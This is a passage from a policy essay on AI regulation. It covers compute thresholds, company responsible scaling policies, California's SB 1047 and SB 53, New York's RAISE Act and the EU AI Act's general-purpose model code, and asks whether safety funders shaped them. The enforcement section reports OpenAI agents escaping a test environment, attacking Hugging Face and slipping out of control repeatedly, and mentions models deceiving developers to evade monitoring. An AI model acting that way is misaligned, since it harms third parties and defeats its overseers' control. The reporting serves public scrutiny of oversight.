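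The best-known critic is Sara Hooker, who co-wrote the paper that suggested 10²⁶ with 23 others, though it carried a disclaimer that they did not necessarily endorse everything in it. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) objects that no government has justified its chosen number, and that the order's threshold covered no model then in use, even though those models were already causing harm. She also argues that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale.

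Her main technical point is that small models increasingly beat large ones. Aya 23 8B, for example, easily outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5 percent of the parameters. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the thresholds count calculations, not parameters, and a small model trained on a huge amount of text can use more compute than a large model trained on little. Still, better data and methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability, as Heim and Koessler accept.

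Hooker would replace the fixed number with one that adjusts automatically to each year's models, and combine it with other measures of risk. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ operations and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028, which could overwhelm a small regulator under a fixed threshold. A moving threshold would keep the number manageable, but it could end scrutiny of a dangerous model just because its competitors had grown larger.

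Heim and Koessler say that Hooker's essay "lacks nuance" about what thresholds are for, but both sides think compute is a poor measure of risk. They differ mainly on whether a crude filter that is easy to apply is worth having.

Critics of thresholds also have employers. Hooker ran the research lab at Cohere, an AI company, and Cohere (2024) turned her essay into advice for policymakers. It isn't obvious which policy would suit the company, but a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would probably have spared it while burdening its larger rivals, so if anything her criticism went against Cohere's short-term interest.

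### Computing after training

In 2024 Heim and Koessler expected that improvements after the main training run would not let a model "leapfrog" several generations of larger models. Fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model, usually took around 1 percent as much compute as the main run. That September OpenAI released o1, which gives better answers when it uses more compute to work through a problem. Thresholds that count only training compute leave out the compute used to answer questions.

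Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, describes two further changes. Developers give models tools and memory that make them far more capable, and they compress strong models until they run on consumer hardware. He suggests that an ability that once needed 10²⁶ training operations might need only 10²⁴ if the model makes many attempts at each problem. These figures are illustrative and don't come from a real model, but such a model would fall below every threshold in the table except the one for biology.

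How much this matters depends on what the threshold is for. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* called the order's approach a "plausible first draft" if the aim was to get OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta to talk to the government. A threshold can still serve that purpose, because the largest developers also conduct the largest training runs, but it has become much worse at identifying which models are dangerous.

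Rules for models in use would be harder to write. Ansari reviews 20 ways to monitor or restrict them. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use, but he judges none of the 20 adequate against a capable government that runs the models itself. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes on users' privacy in a way that counting a company's chips does not.

### What survived the repeal

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after the federal threshold became law. The Commerce Department had proposed detailed reporting rules in September 2024 but had not finalized them. In a second order, Trump told agencies to review everything done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy.

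Some of the institutions and standards associated with the executive order outlasted it. The Chief AI Officers Council, which coordinates AI policy between agencies, continued under Trump, though Desouza (2026) describes its aims as shifting towards faster AI adoption by agencies. The government's testing institute continued under a new name, and state legislators kept using the 10²⁶ threshold.

Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND also continued. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center* records $6 million in August 2024, and its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* records $2.5 million in May 2025, four months after the repeal. RAND still had the money and expertise, but the new administration didn't want this rule.

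Part of the idea returned in 2026, when officials worried about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos and other models. The Trump White House considered requiring government testing and approval before release, according to Encode, an advocacy group. That would have been much stricter than anything in Biden's order. The Revolving Door Project, which tracks corporate influence on the executive branch, says that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks reportedly lobbied Trump against an order regulating frontier models, and that he then issued a softer one. If this is accurate, officials' worry about new models did more to advance strict rules than years of grants had, and a few executives were able to weaken those rules within weeks.

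### Funder influence or a convenient number

The case for funder influence relies on RAND's drafts and the timing of the grants. But Open Philanthropy explained its April 2023 gift by saying it was impressed by Matheny's earlier work on technology and security, which included time in government before he founded CSET. This is funder selection, and it went on for years. Open Philanthropy funded CSET, then funded Matheny at RAND, and people from both institutions advised the White House.

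Convenience explains the choice of compute better than funders' money does. Officials wanted early notice of powerful models, and no other measure could provide it. The EU also chose compute, but set a different threshold. The order also did little to help incumbents, because a reporting requirement would hardly deter a company that can spend $70 million on a training run.

Funded researchers probably had more influence on why officials were looking for powerful models, which convenience doesn't explain. They supplied the idea of a "frontier" model with dangerous abilities and some of the words the order used to define one. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 had also made powerful models an urgent subject in Washington before RAND received its April grant.

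RAND's dated drafts would settle much of the argument. If the White House had a compute threshold in its text before RAND sent anything, RAND only refined a decision that officials had already made. If the threshold first appeared in RAND's version, the critics would have a much stronger case, but they would still have to show that RAND would have written something else without Open Philanthropy's money.

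## Company safety policies that became law

Officials use compute thresholds to decide which developers to watch. Company safety policies describe how those developers will handle a dangerous model. An evaluator that relied on donations and a company that would have to obey the resulting law both helped invent these policies, which went from a proposal to a state law in about two years.

### How the policies work

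A company safety policy is a set of if-then promises. If a model can do some dangerous thing, the company will take certain precautions, and if it can't take them, it will stop. METR, the non-profit evaluator, still went by the name ARC Evals when it set out the idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). One of its examples was a model that could help terrorists build a biological weapon. A company that followed METR's advice would take five steps:

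1. Name the dangerous ability in advance.
2. Test models regularly for early signs of it.
3. Set a trigger level, meaning a test result beyond which existing precautions are no longer enough.
4. Prepare stronger safeguards. For this example, users must be unable to get the model's help with weapons, and terrorists must be unable to steal the model.
5. Stop if the safeguards aren't ready. A company that can't block misuse doesn't release the model, even to its own staff. A company that can't prevent theft doesn't develop more models with the same ability.

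METR also wanted outsiders to be able to check whether a company was keeping its promises.

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into "AI Safety Levels", named after laboratory biosafety levels. In May 2025 it activated the third level, which includes filters that block dangerous questions and answers about chemical and biological weapons. It left the higher levels largely undefined until it knew more about stronger models.

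The trigger level has turned out to be the hardest part. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models eventually passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, which was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are usually available by the time such a study ends. A promise to act at a certain level is much less useful if nobody can tell when a model has reached that level.

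METR also suggested an exception. A developer could exceed its own limits if its rivals were creating an unacceptable risk and it had tried everything else, including campaigning hard for regulation. It would then have to admit openly that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic's promise to stop was always weaker than it sounded. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company's first policy had a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency", and that the second version widened it to cover any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

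### From METR to Seoul

Anthropic published its policy on 19 September 2023, and METR published its proposal a week later. METR credited much of the thinking to Paul Christiano, the founder of its parent organisation, and thanked Holden Karnofsky for help with the wording. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, and his wife is Anthropic's president. The publication dates can't show whether the donors, the evaluator or the company had the most influence, because the same few people were talking to one another throughout.

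METR hoped the policies would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry, and would give everyone "practice" for later rules. *RSPs are pauses done right*, an October 2023 forum post by the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, argued that campaigners for a pause had no coherent policy and offered company safety policies as a concrete one. Readers worried that METR's page presented the policies as a substitute for regulation or a global pause, so later that month METR edited it to say that it intended them as a first step and expected voluntary promises to be insufficient. This is good evidence that METR did not design the policies to prevent legislation, though others could still use them for that.

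OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published similar policies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish a safety policy before the next summit, in February 2025, and to define the level at which a risk would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. The commitments set no penalty for breaking them. More companies signed later, but only 12 companies had published a policy by December 2025.

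### SB 1047

California's legislature tried to turn these promises into legal requirements. SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have required the largest developers to write and follow a safety policy and to be able to shut down every copy of a model under their control. It would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of at least $500 million in damage. It would also have required a yearly outside audit starting in 2026.

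The bill would have let the attorney general sue a developer whose violation caused harm. The penalty for a first violation could have been up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, which is $10 million for a model that took $100 million of computing. A court could also have asked whether the developer had taken reasonable care, so following a weak policy exactly might not have been a defence.

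Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 1047. One was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had received money from Open Philanthropy. Another was Encode, a youth-led group that has received grants from the Omidyar Network. The third was Economic Security California Action, part of an organisation that Chris Hughes, another co-founder of Facebook, helped start to campaign on economic inequality. Donors from both the safety and ethics sides of the field therefore had grantees supporting the same bill, which is evidence against the idea that one side was crowding out the other.

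OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. The AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM, wanted exceptions for open models. Elon Musk, who owned a competing AI company, supported the bill. Anthropic first asked for amendments, and legislators dropped a planned new agency and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. Dario Amodei then wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Pho (2026) recalls in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening in a state bill and asked Newsom to veto it.

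The governor vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main stated objection was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and ignored whether models were being used in risky settings. The AI Now Institute, which usually criticises the safety field, saw the industry's campaign as a sign that companies would fight even a narrow set of binding duties. This seems right. Safety philanthropists' grantees worked for the bill and the legislature passed it, but opponents with more money and better access to the governor stopped it.

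### The expert report and SB 53

Newsom then sought advice from a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 and ran an AI start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz, which had campaigned against the bill. A politician can choose advisers sympathetic to his own doubts, just as a funder can.

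The group's *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommended transparency, outside checks on companies' claims, reporting of dangerous incidents and protection for whistleblowers. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while giving government the means to check them. Legislators cited the California report by name in the findings at the start of SB 53, the bill Wiener wrote next. That citation is much clearer evidence of research reaching a law than the overlapping phrases in Biden's executive order.

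People who work on these rules also move between organisations with an interest in them. Singer and colleagues disclose that their co-author Cuéllar is now at Anthropic, two other co-authors are at Coefficient Giving, and a fourth has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. One of their advisers has gone to OpenAI. All of them moved after finishing their work on *Trust but Verify*, so the new jobs don't show that anyone paid for its conclusions. But a writer who expects to work for a developer or a large donor may be reluctant to offend either.

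Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The law applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and a model above the 10²⁶ compute threshold (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

| Part of the policy | What companies had promised | What SB 53 requires |
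|---|---|---|
| Trigger levels | Each company sets its own | Each company sets its own and publishes how |
| Safeguards | Each company chooses its own | The company must follow its published policy, but there is no minimum |
| Stopping | Seoul signers would not develop or release a model above their own risk limit | No duty to stop |
| Outside testing | Varied by company | The company must explain its approach, but needs no audit |
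| Changes | Allowed | Allowed, with published reasons within 30 days |
| Serious incidents | Few firm promises | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

SB 53 copied some of the companies' promises, but it also forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, protects whistleblowers and requires regular reports on the risks from models that companies use only internally. It lets the companies decide on trigger levels and safeguards, which are the centre of any safety policy. The promise to stop, which is the part most likely to cost the companies money, did not become law.

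An analysis for the California Legislature lists the sponsors of SB 53 as Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project. Two of the three had already sponsored the earlier, stricter bill. Nick Beckstead, who had run the FTX Future Fund, co-founded the Secure AI Project. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill and that legislators traded away provisions on safety and liability. The safety donors' grantees settled for what they could get after the stricter bill failed, so the law is a better guide to what the companies would tolerate than to what those donors wanted.

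The main difference between the bills is that SB 53 doesn't expose a developer to a lawsuit for releasing an unreasonably dangerous model. Newsom's reasons for the veto don't explain this difference. He objected that the earlier bill covered only the largest models, whatever people used them for, but SB 53 does too.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, the original version would have stopped a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the whole text. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), legislators could not at first accept so much weakening, and the two sides seemed deadlocked. Legislative leaders then got her to restore some of what she had removed, and she signed the act in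 December on condition that the legislature amend it the next year. The final version dates from March 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

New York's frontier AI law is close to California's SB 53. Large developers must write, publish and follow a safety policy, but the law doesn't require them to stop if their safeguards fail. It is stricter than SB 53 in some ways. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, repeat violations carry penalties of up to $3 million, and a new office in the state's financial regulator can write further rules. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) also notes that developers must disclose who owns them.

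New York's law is a stronger candidate for corrosive capture than California's. The legislature's text could serve as the account of the public interest in Carpenter and Moss's test, and Governor Hochul's rewrite moved away from it. Andrews, writing for the IAPP, reports that the changes came after pressure from the technology industry. But Hochul also had a respectable reason for them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes a memorandum in which she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Copying California also spared companies two conflicting sets of rules. Records of her staff's meetings with companies might show whether industry pressure or these policy concerns mattered more.

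Illinois has since passed a similar law, so three large states now have much the same framework.

### The frameworks that lost ground

Lawmakers kept the company safety policy but dropped several other proposals. SB 1047 included liability and the power to shut models down, but SB 53 has neither, and both states dropped the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. Other critics wanted a different kind of law. In Tech Policy Press, staff of the AI Now Institute called for testing before release, stronger competition law, limits on companies' use of personal data, and bans on the worst uses of AI.

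There is little evidence that SB 53 crowded out such ideas. In October 2025, two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom signed a law on companion chatbots that dealt with harm to children and suicidal users. He also vetoed SB 7, a union-backed bill that would have limited employers' use of automated systems to discipline and fire workers. The legislature passed both bills in the same session as SB 53. Opposition from business groups is a simpler explanation for SB 7's failure than competition from a law on catastrophic risk.

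More plausibly, one safety framework displaced another. Once SB 53 was law, Hochul could offer New York's legislators a tested text that companies already had to follow, and the stricter bill looked unusual by comparison.

### Do technical safety claims weaken the law?

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies use safety techniques to steer governments towards voluntary standards. They build on the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between avoiding an existing law and getting a friendlier law in the future. Lobbying is the usual way to get a friendlier law, but Yew and Judge think tests of AI models can serve the same purpose.

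Yew and Judge argue that companies describe safety tests as rigorous enough to show when a model has become dangerous, which makes a voluntary policy look sufficient. Companies also say that the science of testing is too young to support detailed laws. In his letter on SB 1047, for example, Amodei called the newness of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early." In Yew and Judge's view, companies then fund university research on testing and support government testing institutes, which makes the voluntary system look more scientific and gives lawmakers a reason to postpone binding rules. They compare outside evaluators to the credit rating agencies that Wall Street banks paid to rate their bonds, which gave the agencies an incentive to rate those bonds favorably.

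The comparison fits METR less well than some other evaluators, because METR refuses money from AI companies. Yew and Judge don't claim that the tests are useless. Most of their evidence concerns what companies told officials, and little of it covers how officials responded. Yew and Judge have both worked at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Open Philanthropy helped to launch, so safety money evidently doesn't stop researchers from criticising the safety industry.

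Defenders of company policies reply that workable rules usually come from tested practice. METR made this argument in 2023, predicting that companies' experience, and the staff who had gained it, would help governments write better regulation. Without tested practice to draw on, a legislature may require a test that doesn't exist.

SB 53 gives some support to each side. Legislators wrote in its findings that the major developers had already adopted safety policies as "an industry best practice". They added that not all companies reported consistently, so mandatory reporting was necessary. California passed the law even though these voluntary policies existed, contrary to what the strongest form of Yew and Judge's argument would suggest. But most of the law's content came from those policies, which the companies had written.

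### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The second part of the defence is that a law stops companies from backing out. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) gives this some theoretical support. It models a company that builds a general-purpose AI system and another that adapts it to a particular use. Suitable safety standards for both companies act as a commitment that makes the product safer and better than it would be without regulation. Weak standards for the second company alone can reduce safety. SB 53 avoids that mistake because it regulates the first company, but it sets no minimum safety standard, so it doesn't meet the condition for the good result.

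On 24 February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published the third version of its policy. In the original, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that its safety levels "implicitly" required it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. The new version dropped this requirement. Anthropic said it would keep its existing safeguards whatever its competitors did, but most of the stronger safeguards became recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised regular reports on the risks of its models and a public list of safety goals, which it described as non-binding.

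Anthropic's reasons were that its trigger levels had proved ambiguous, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and no company could meet the highest security standards alone. It also argued that if it paused while others continued, it would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research. Karnofsky, who had helped word METR's proposal and by then worked at Anthropic, led the rewrite.

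Williams and Freund, who work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, disliked the change at first but later accepted most of it. They had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and the exception for competitors would have let it continue anyway. They preferred an open retreat to a promise Anthropic would not keep. Other observers were angrier. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now considered such commitments worthless.

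The episode supports Yew and Judge on an important point. In 2024 Amodei cited the immature science of testing as a reason for caution about laws, and in 2026 Anthropic cited it as a reason to loosen its own policy. Anthropic's argument about competitors also supports regulation, since a law that binds every developer removes the competitive disadvantage of being careful. Williams and Freund say that, by its own logic, Anthropic should campaign harder for stronger rules.

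SB 53 did not prevent the retreat. It does not require companies to pause, and it lets them change their policies if they publish the changes and their reasons. Anthropic also keeps a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal duties, so much of the policy it rewrote may not have been enforceable. The law may encourage this separation. Breaking a promise in the compliance document can cost a company $1 million, while missing a goal in the other policy would only embarrass it, so its lawyers have a reason to move ambitious promises into the other policy. By the end of May 2026, Anthropic had revised its policy three more times.

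The law does limit how far a company can retreat from its safety commitments. A large developer in California can't legally stop publishing a safety policy, hide a serious incident or ignore the policy it has published.

### Enforcement so far

In February 2026 the Midas Project, Johnston's watchdog group, made an early accusation under SB 53, claiming that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model with high cybersecurity risk, without the safeguards its own policy required. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the group had misread the policy but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". The dispute shows a weakness in any law that holds companies to rules they wrote themselves, because vaguer rules are harder to break.

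A more serious case followed in July, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. Pho reports that, according to the state, the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. The law requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only in limited circumstances. SB 1047 would have required reports when a model acted on its own in a way that increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. The Hugging Face attack would probably have qualified, and Wiener said Newsom should have signed the earlier bill.

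California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, investigated anyway. He subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September and sued it on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance (p. 1), both much older than SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, failed to follow its own internal policies and lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also accuses it of withholding details of those incidents from his investigators. OpenAI responded that he was singling it out for a problem that every major AI company had identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*).

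If Bonta wins, company safety policies will have had legal force in California before any legislature adopted them, because a business can already violate consumer law by misleading the public about its precautions. The case could also restore some of what SB 1047's supporters lost. Bonta is asking for money and a court order to stop OpenAI's dangerous testing. SB 53 does not provide for such an order and caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

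## The EU AI Act and its code for general-purpose models

American lawmakers had almost no AI law in place when safety groups and companies brought them proposals, but the European Union already had a draft. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT was released, and based it on older EU law on product safety and fundamental rights.

### What the Act covers and where it came from

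The Act mostly regulates uses of AI, with stricter duties for uses that could do more harm.

- It bans a few practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour. The bans come mainly from concern for fundamental rights.
- It treats AI as high-risk in eight areas, including hiring, education, policing and migration, and in some products such as medical devices. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must check its training data, make human oversight possible and declare that it meets the rules. EU product safety law treats machinery and toys in much the same way, with the same CE mark at the end.
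- It sets separate duties for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. The 2021 draft had none, and legislators added them during the negotiations.

*The politics of Artificial Intelligence regulation and governance reform* (2022) traces the EU's policy back to 2017 and to the protection of consumers and fundamental rights. Fear of an AI catastrophe played little part. The ethics professor Thomas Metzinger asked the Commission's expert group on AI to draw red lines around systems that people can no longer understand and control. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, says in *Byte by byte* (2023) that the group did not take him seriously. In *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023), it says that industry dominated the group and lobbied for companies to assess their own high-risk systems.

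The Commission also held a public consultation in 2020, which asked respondents to rate six possible requirements, such as human oversight and good training data, from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important). Among organisations in the EU, businesses gave an average of about 4.2, research institutions 4.5 and campaign groups 4.7. Technology companies didn't differ measurably from other businesses. Companies wanted weaker rules than everyone else, but few objected to having rules. But a high rating didn't commit a company to anything, and the questions were too general to show which clauses a company would oppose.

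In written comments, a technology trade association warned that strict liability would have a "chilling effect on innovation", while PICUM, which works for undocumented migrants, wanted outsiders to check that companies complied. The finished Act favoured the trade association's side on both points. It has no strict liability, and it lets providers assess most high-risk systems themselves. In 2025 the Commission also abandoned a separate proposed law that would have helped consumers claim compensation for harm from AI.

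### The campaign to include general-purpose models

The 2021 draft's rules for an AI system depended on its intended purpose, but a language model can be used for almost anything. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, compare regulating such a model under the Act to fitting a square peg into a round hole. A firm that used OpenAI's GPT-3 to rank job applicants would have had to meet the high-risk rules, while OpenAI might have had no duties, even if its model had caused bias in the rankings.

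The Future of Life Institute, whose backers have included Elon Musk, published its first position paper on the Act in August 2021. Slovenia, which then chaired the Council of EU governments, soon added an article on general-purpose systems to the draft. Shrishak and Uuk (2022) complained that Slovenia's text still failed to address the harms. In *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), the institute proposed its own text, which would have required developers to consider foreseeable misuse, keep checking for new risks, register their systems in an EU database and pass an assessment by an outside body before release.

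The institute is known for warning about human extinction, but its 2022 proposal didn't mention extinction. It discussed anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3, leaks of personal data and the burden on small European firms that build on American models. It also asked for the CE mark. In this case an existing framework changed what a safety group asked for, while critics claim the influence runs the other way.

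Rights groups wanted much the same thing. Kris Shrishak worked for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and Risto Uuk for the Future of Life Institute. That October, ten civil society organisations, including European Digital Rights (EDRi) and Access Now, joined the institute in asking for duties on developers, according to Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022). In April 2023 the AI Now Institute and Timnit Gebru, both prominent critics of the safety field, helped lead a brief with the same central demand. As with SB 1047 in California, donors from both camps funded groups on the same side.

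Slovenia's article came about a year before ChatGPT, so public excitement about chatbots can't explain why the subject came up. The institute's campaign is a more plausible explanation. NEWS.am, summarising a Politico article, reports that the institute influenced some of the Act's most controversial parts and that Google and Microsoft lost arguments to it. But the gap in the draft was obvious to anyone who tried to apply the draft to GPT-3, and other groups had noticed the gap too. The institute probably made general-purpose models a more prominent issue in 2022 than they would otherwise have been, but ChatGPT raised their prominence far more after November 2022.

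### OpenAI's requests

OpenAI sent officials a seven-page paper on the Act in September 2022. Perrigo (2023) obtained it through freedom of information requests for the TIME report *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system "by itself". It opposed an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if its text or images could pass for authentic human work. It also wanted exceptions for uses such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions, and freedom to update a model for safety reasons without a long official assessment.

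The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the disputed amendment. It also contained an exemption that Daniel Leufer of Access Now said "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views.

Google and Microsoft, like OpenAI, wanted the burden to fall on companies that put a model to a risky use. Axel Voss, a conservative member of the Parliament who had earlier suggested covering general-purpose systems, objected in 2023 that a similar proposal would make many harmless activities high-risk. He had a point, since even a program that writes birthday greetings can produce text that passes for human writing. The documents show what OpenAI wanted, but officials had their own reasons to agree.

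They are better evidence about OpenAI's sincerity. Sam Altman asked the US Senate for AI licensing in May 2023, after OpenAI had spent months arguing in Brussels for lighter obligations. This fits what Wei and colleagues' interviewees said about companies that favour regulation in public.

The Parliament still voted to regulate the models. It created a separate category for "foundation models", a term from a Stanford paper, and largely copied the paper's definition, so academic research did affect the text. The Parliament's version would have required developers to address foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. OpenAI told TIME that it supported the separate category.

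### Mistral and the national governments

American companies had excellent access in Brussels. In *Byte by byte*, Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI with senior Commission officials in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Meta sent governments a 134-page document with its preferred wording beside each institution's position. Microsoft asked them to delete references to independent experts. Yet in October 2023 negotiators were still considering regular outside audits for the most capable models.

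European start-ups then achieved what American companies had not. *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (Wang, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, traces the decisions and concludes that local companies had better access, more credibility and values closer to those of European officials. Microsoft had told the Commission in March to regulate applications of AI and not the technology. Aleph Alpha, a German start-up, made the same argument to the German government, where it had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries in six months. In November, France, Germany and Italy issued a joint paper that said the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such" (Rinke, *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation*). The three governments wanted only codes of conduct for foundation models.

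In France the company was Mistral, which had 22 employees. Its adviser and main lobbyist was Cédric O, a former minister for digital affairs with good access to President Emmanuel Macron. As a minister in 2022, O said, "we need more regulation". A year later he wrote that the proposed rules would in effect prohibit European language models. According to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), his Mistral shares had reportedly earned him €23 million, and France's transparency authority had restricted his lobbying of former colleagues. Money appears to have changed his view, but France had no leading AI developer to protect in 2022, and a politician without shares might have changed his mind too.

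Former Google chief Eric Schmidt, whose Schmidt Sciences funds AI safety research, was a major investor in Mistral. Corporate Europe Observatory describes him as a long-standing opponent of EU AI regulation. His funding of safety research suggests that grants do not always follow a donor's business interests.

The Future of Life Institute responded with a campaign called *Save the EU AI Act*. The Parliament's negotiators walked out of one meeting, and the two sides reached a deal in December after 36 hours of talks. The table compares some of the main requests with the law the EU adopted in 2024.

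| Request | Who wanted it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Put duties on developers of general-purpose models | Future of Life Institute, rights groups | Adopted |
| Require an outside assessment before release | Future of Life Institute | Rejected |
| Don't treat these models as high-risk by default | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft | Adopted |
| Limit duties to the most capable models | Microsoft | Partly adopted: all developers have some duties, but the strictest apply above 10²⁵ training calculations |
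| Remove references to independent experts | Microsoft | Adopted: developers must test the most capable models but needn't use outsiders |
| Drop disclosure of copyrighted training material | Google, Microsoft, Meta | Rejected: developers must publish a summary of their training data |
| Rely on codes of conduct alone | France, Germany, Italy | Rejected, though a voluntary code explains how to meet the duties |

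Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, called the result "perfectly manageable". Corporate Europe Observatory noted that GPT-4 was then the only model above the compute threshold, so the strictest duties didn't affect Mistral.

Two months later Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether the deal had been in preparation during the negotiations, when people involved noticed that the big American companies had eased off. Nobody has shown that it was. France and Germany both wanted an AI industry of their own, which was reason enough for their position without Microsoft or a funded research programme. Stanislas Polu, the founder of another French start-up, wrote after a dinner with Macron that the state had made an announcement based on something Polu had said the week before.

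### Who wrote the code of practice

The Act leaves open how a developer should meet many of its duties. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) explains that the code of practice fills in the details while standards bodies write permanent technical standards. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies with the law.

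In September 2024 the Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, and about 1,000 people took part. One of the chairs was the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. A vice-chair was Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, who had led the paper that suggested a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. Open Philanthropy has funded the Centre, so AI safety funding had a much more direct link to the code than to the original Act. But the chairs also included Marietje Schaake, a former member of the Parliament who has long criticised the power of technology companies.

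Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, written with the German group LobbyControl, describes unequal access to these experts. Developers had their own workshops with the chairs. Everyone else submitted questions through an app before large online meetings, where they couldn't speak or type comments. Civil society got a separate workshop only after the third draft, when officials said only minor changes were still possible. Google had complained that other participants "heavily outweighed" developers. They did outnumber developers, but the developers' workshops with the chairs gave them much better access than a place in a meeting of a thousand people.

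The Commission also hired three outside organisations to help run the process, all with ties to large developers. One was the think tank CEPS, whose corporate members, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, paid €15,000 to €30,000 a year. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the two campaign groups complained about this to the European Ombudsman. The groups' own sources said that the contractors organised meetings and summarised comments. This work could have affected which comments the chairs noticed, but nobody has identified a clause that the contractors changed.

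### How discrimination became a lesser risk

Under the code's safety chapter, developers of the most capable models are asked to write a company safety policy and assess "systemic risks". The list of those risks and the rules on copyright changed from draft to draft.

| Version | Discrimination and other rights | Copyright |
|---|---|---|
| First draft (November 2024) | Large-scale discrimination is a systemic risk | Developers must check data they get from others |
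| Second draft (December 2024) | Large-scale illegal discrimination stays on the mandatory list; other risks to rights go on a new optional list | Similar duties remain |
| Third draft (March 2025) | Discrimination moves to the optional list | Developers make "reasonable efforts" |
| Final code (July 2025) | Developers must consider risks to rights, but decide whether any are systemic | Five measures, including respect for owners' refusals when collecting web pages |

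The final code names four risks that every developer who signs the safety chapter must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

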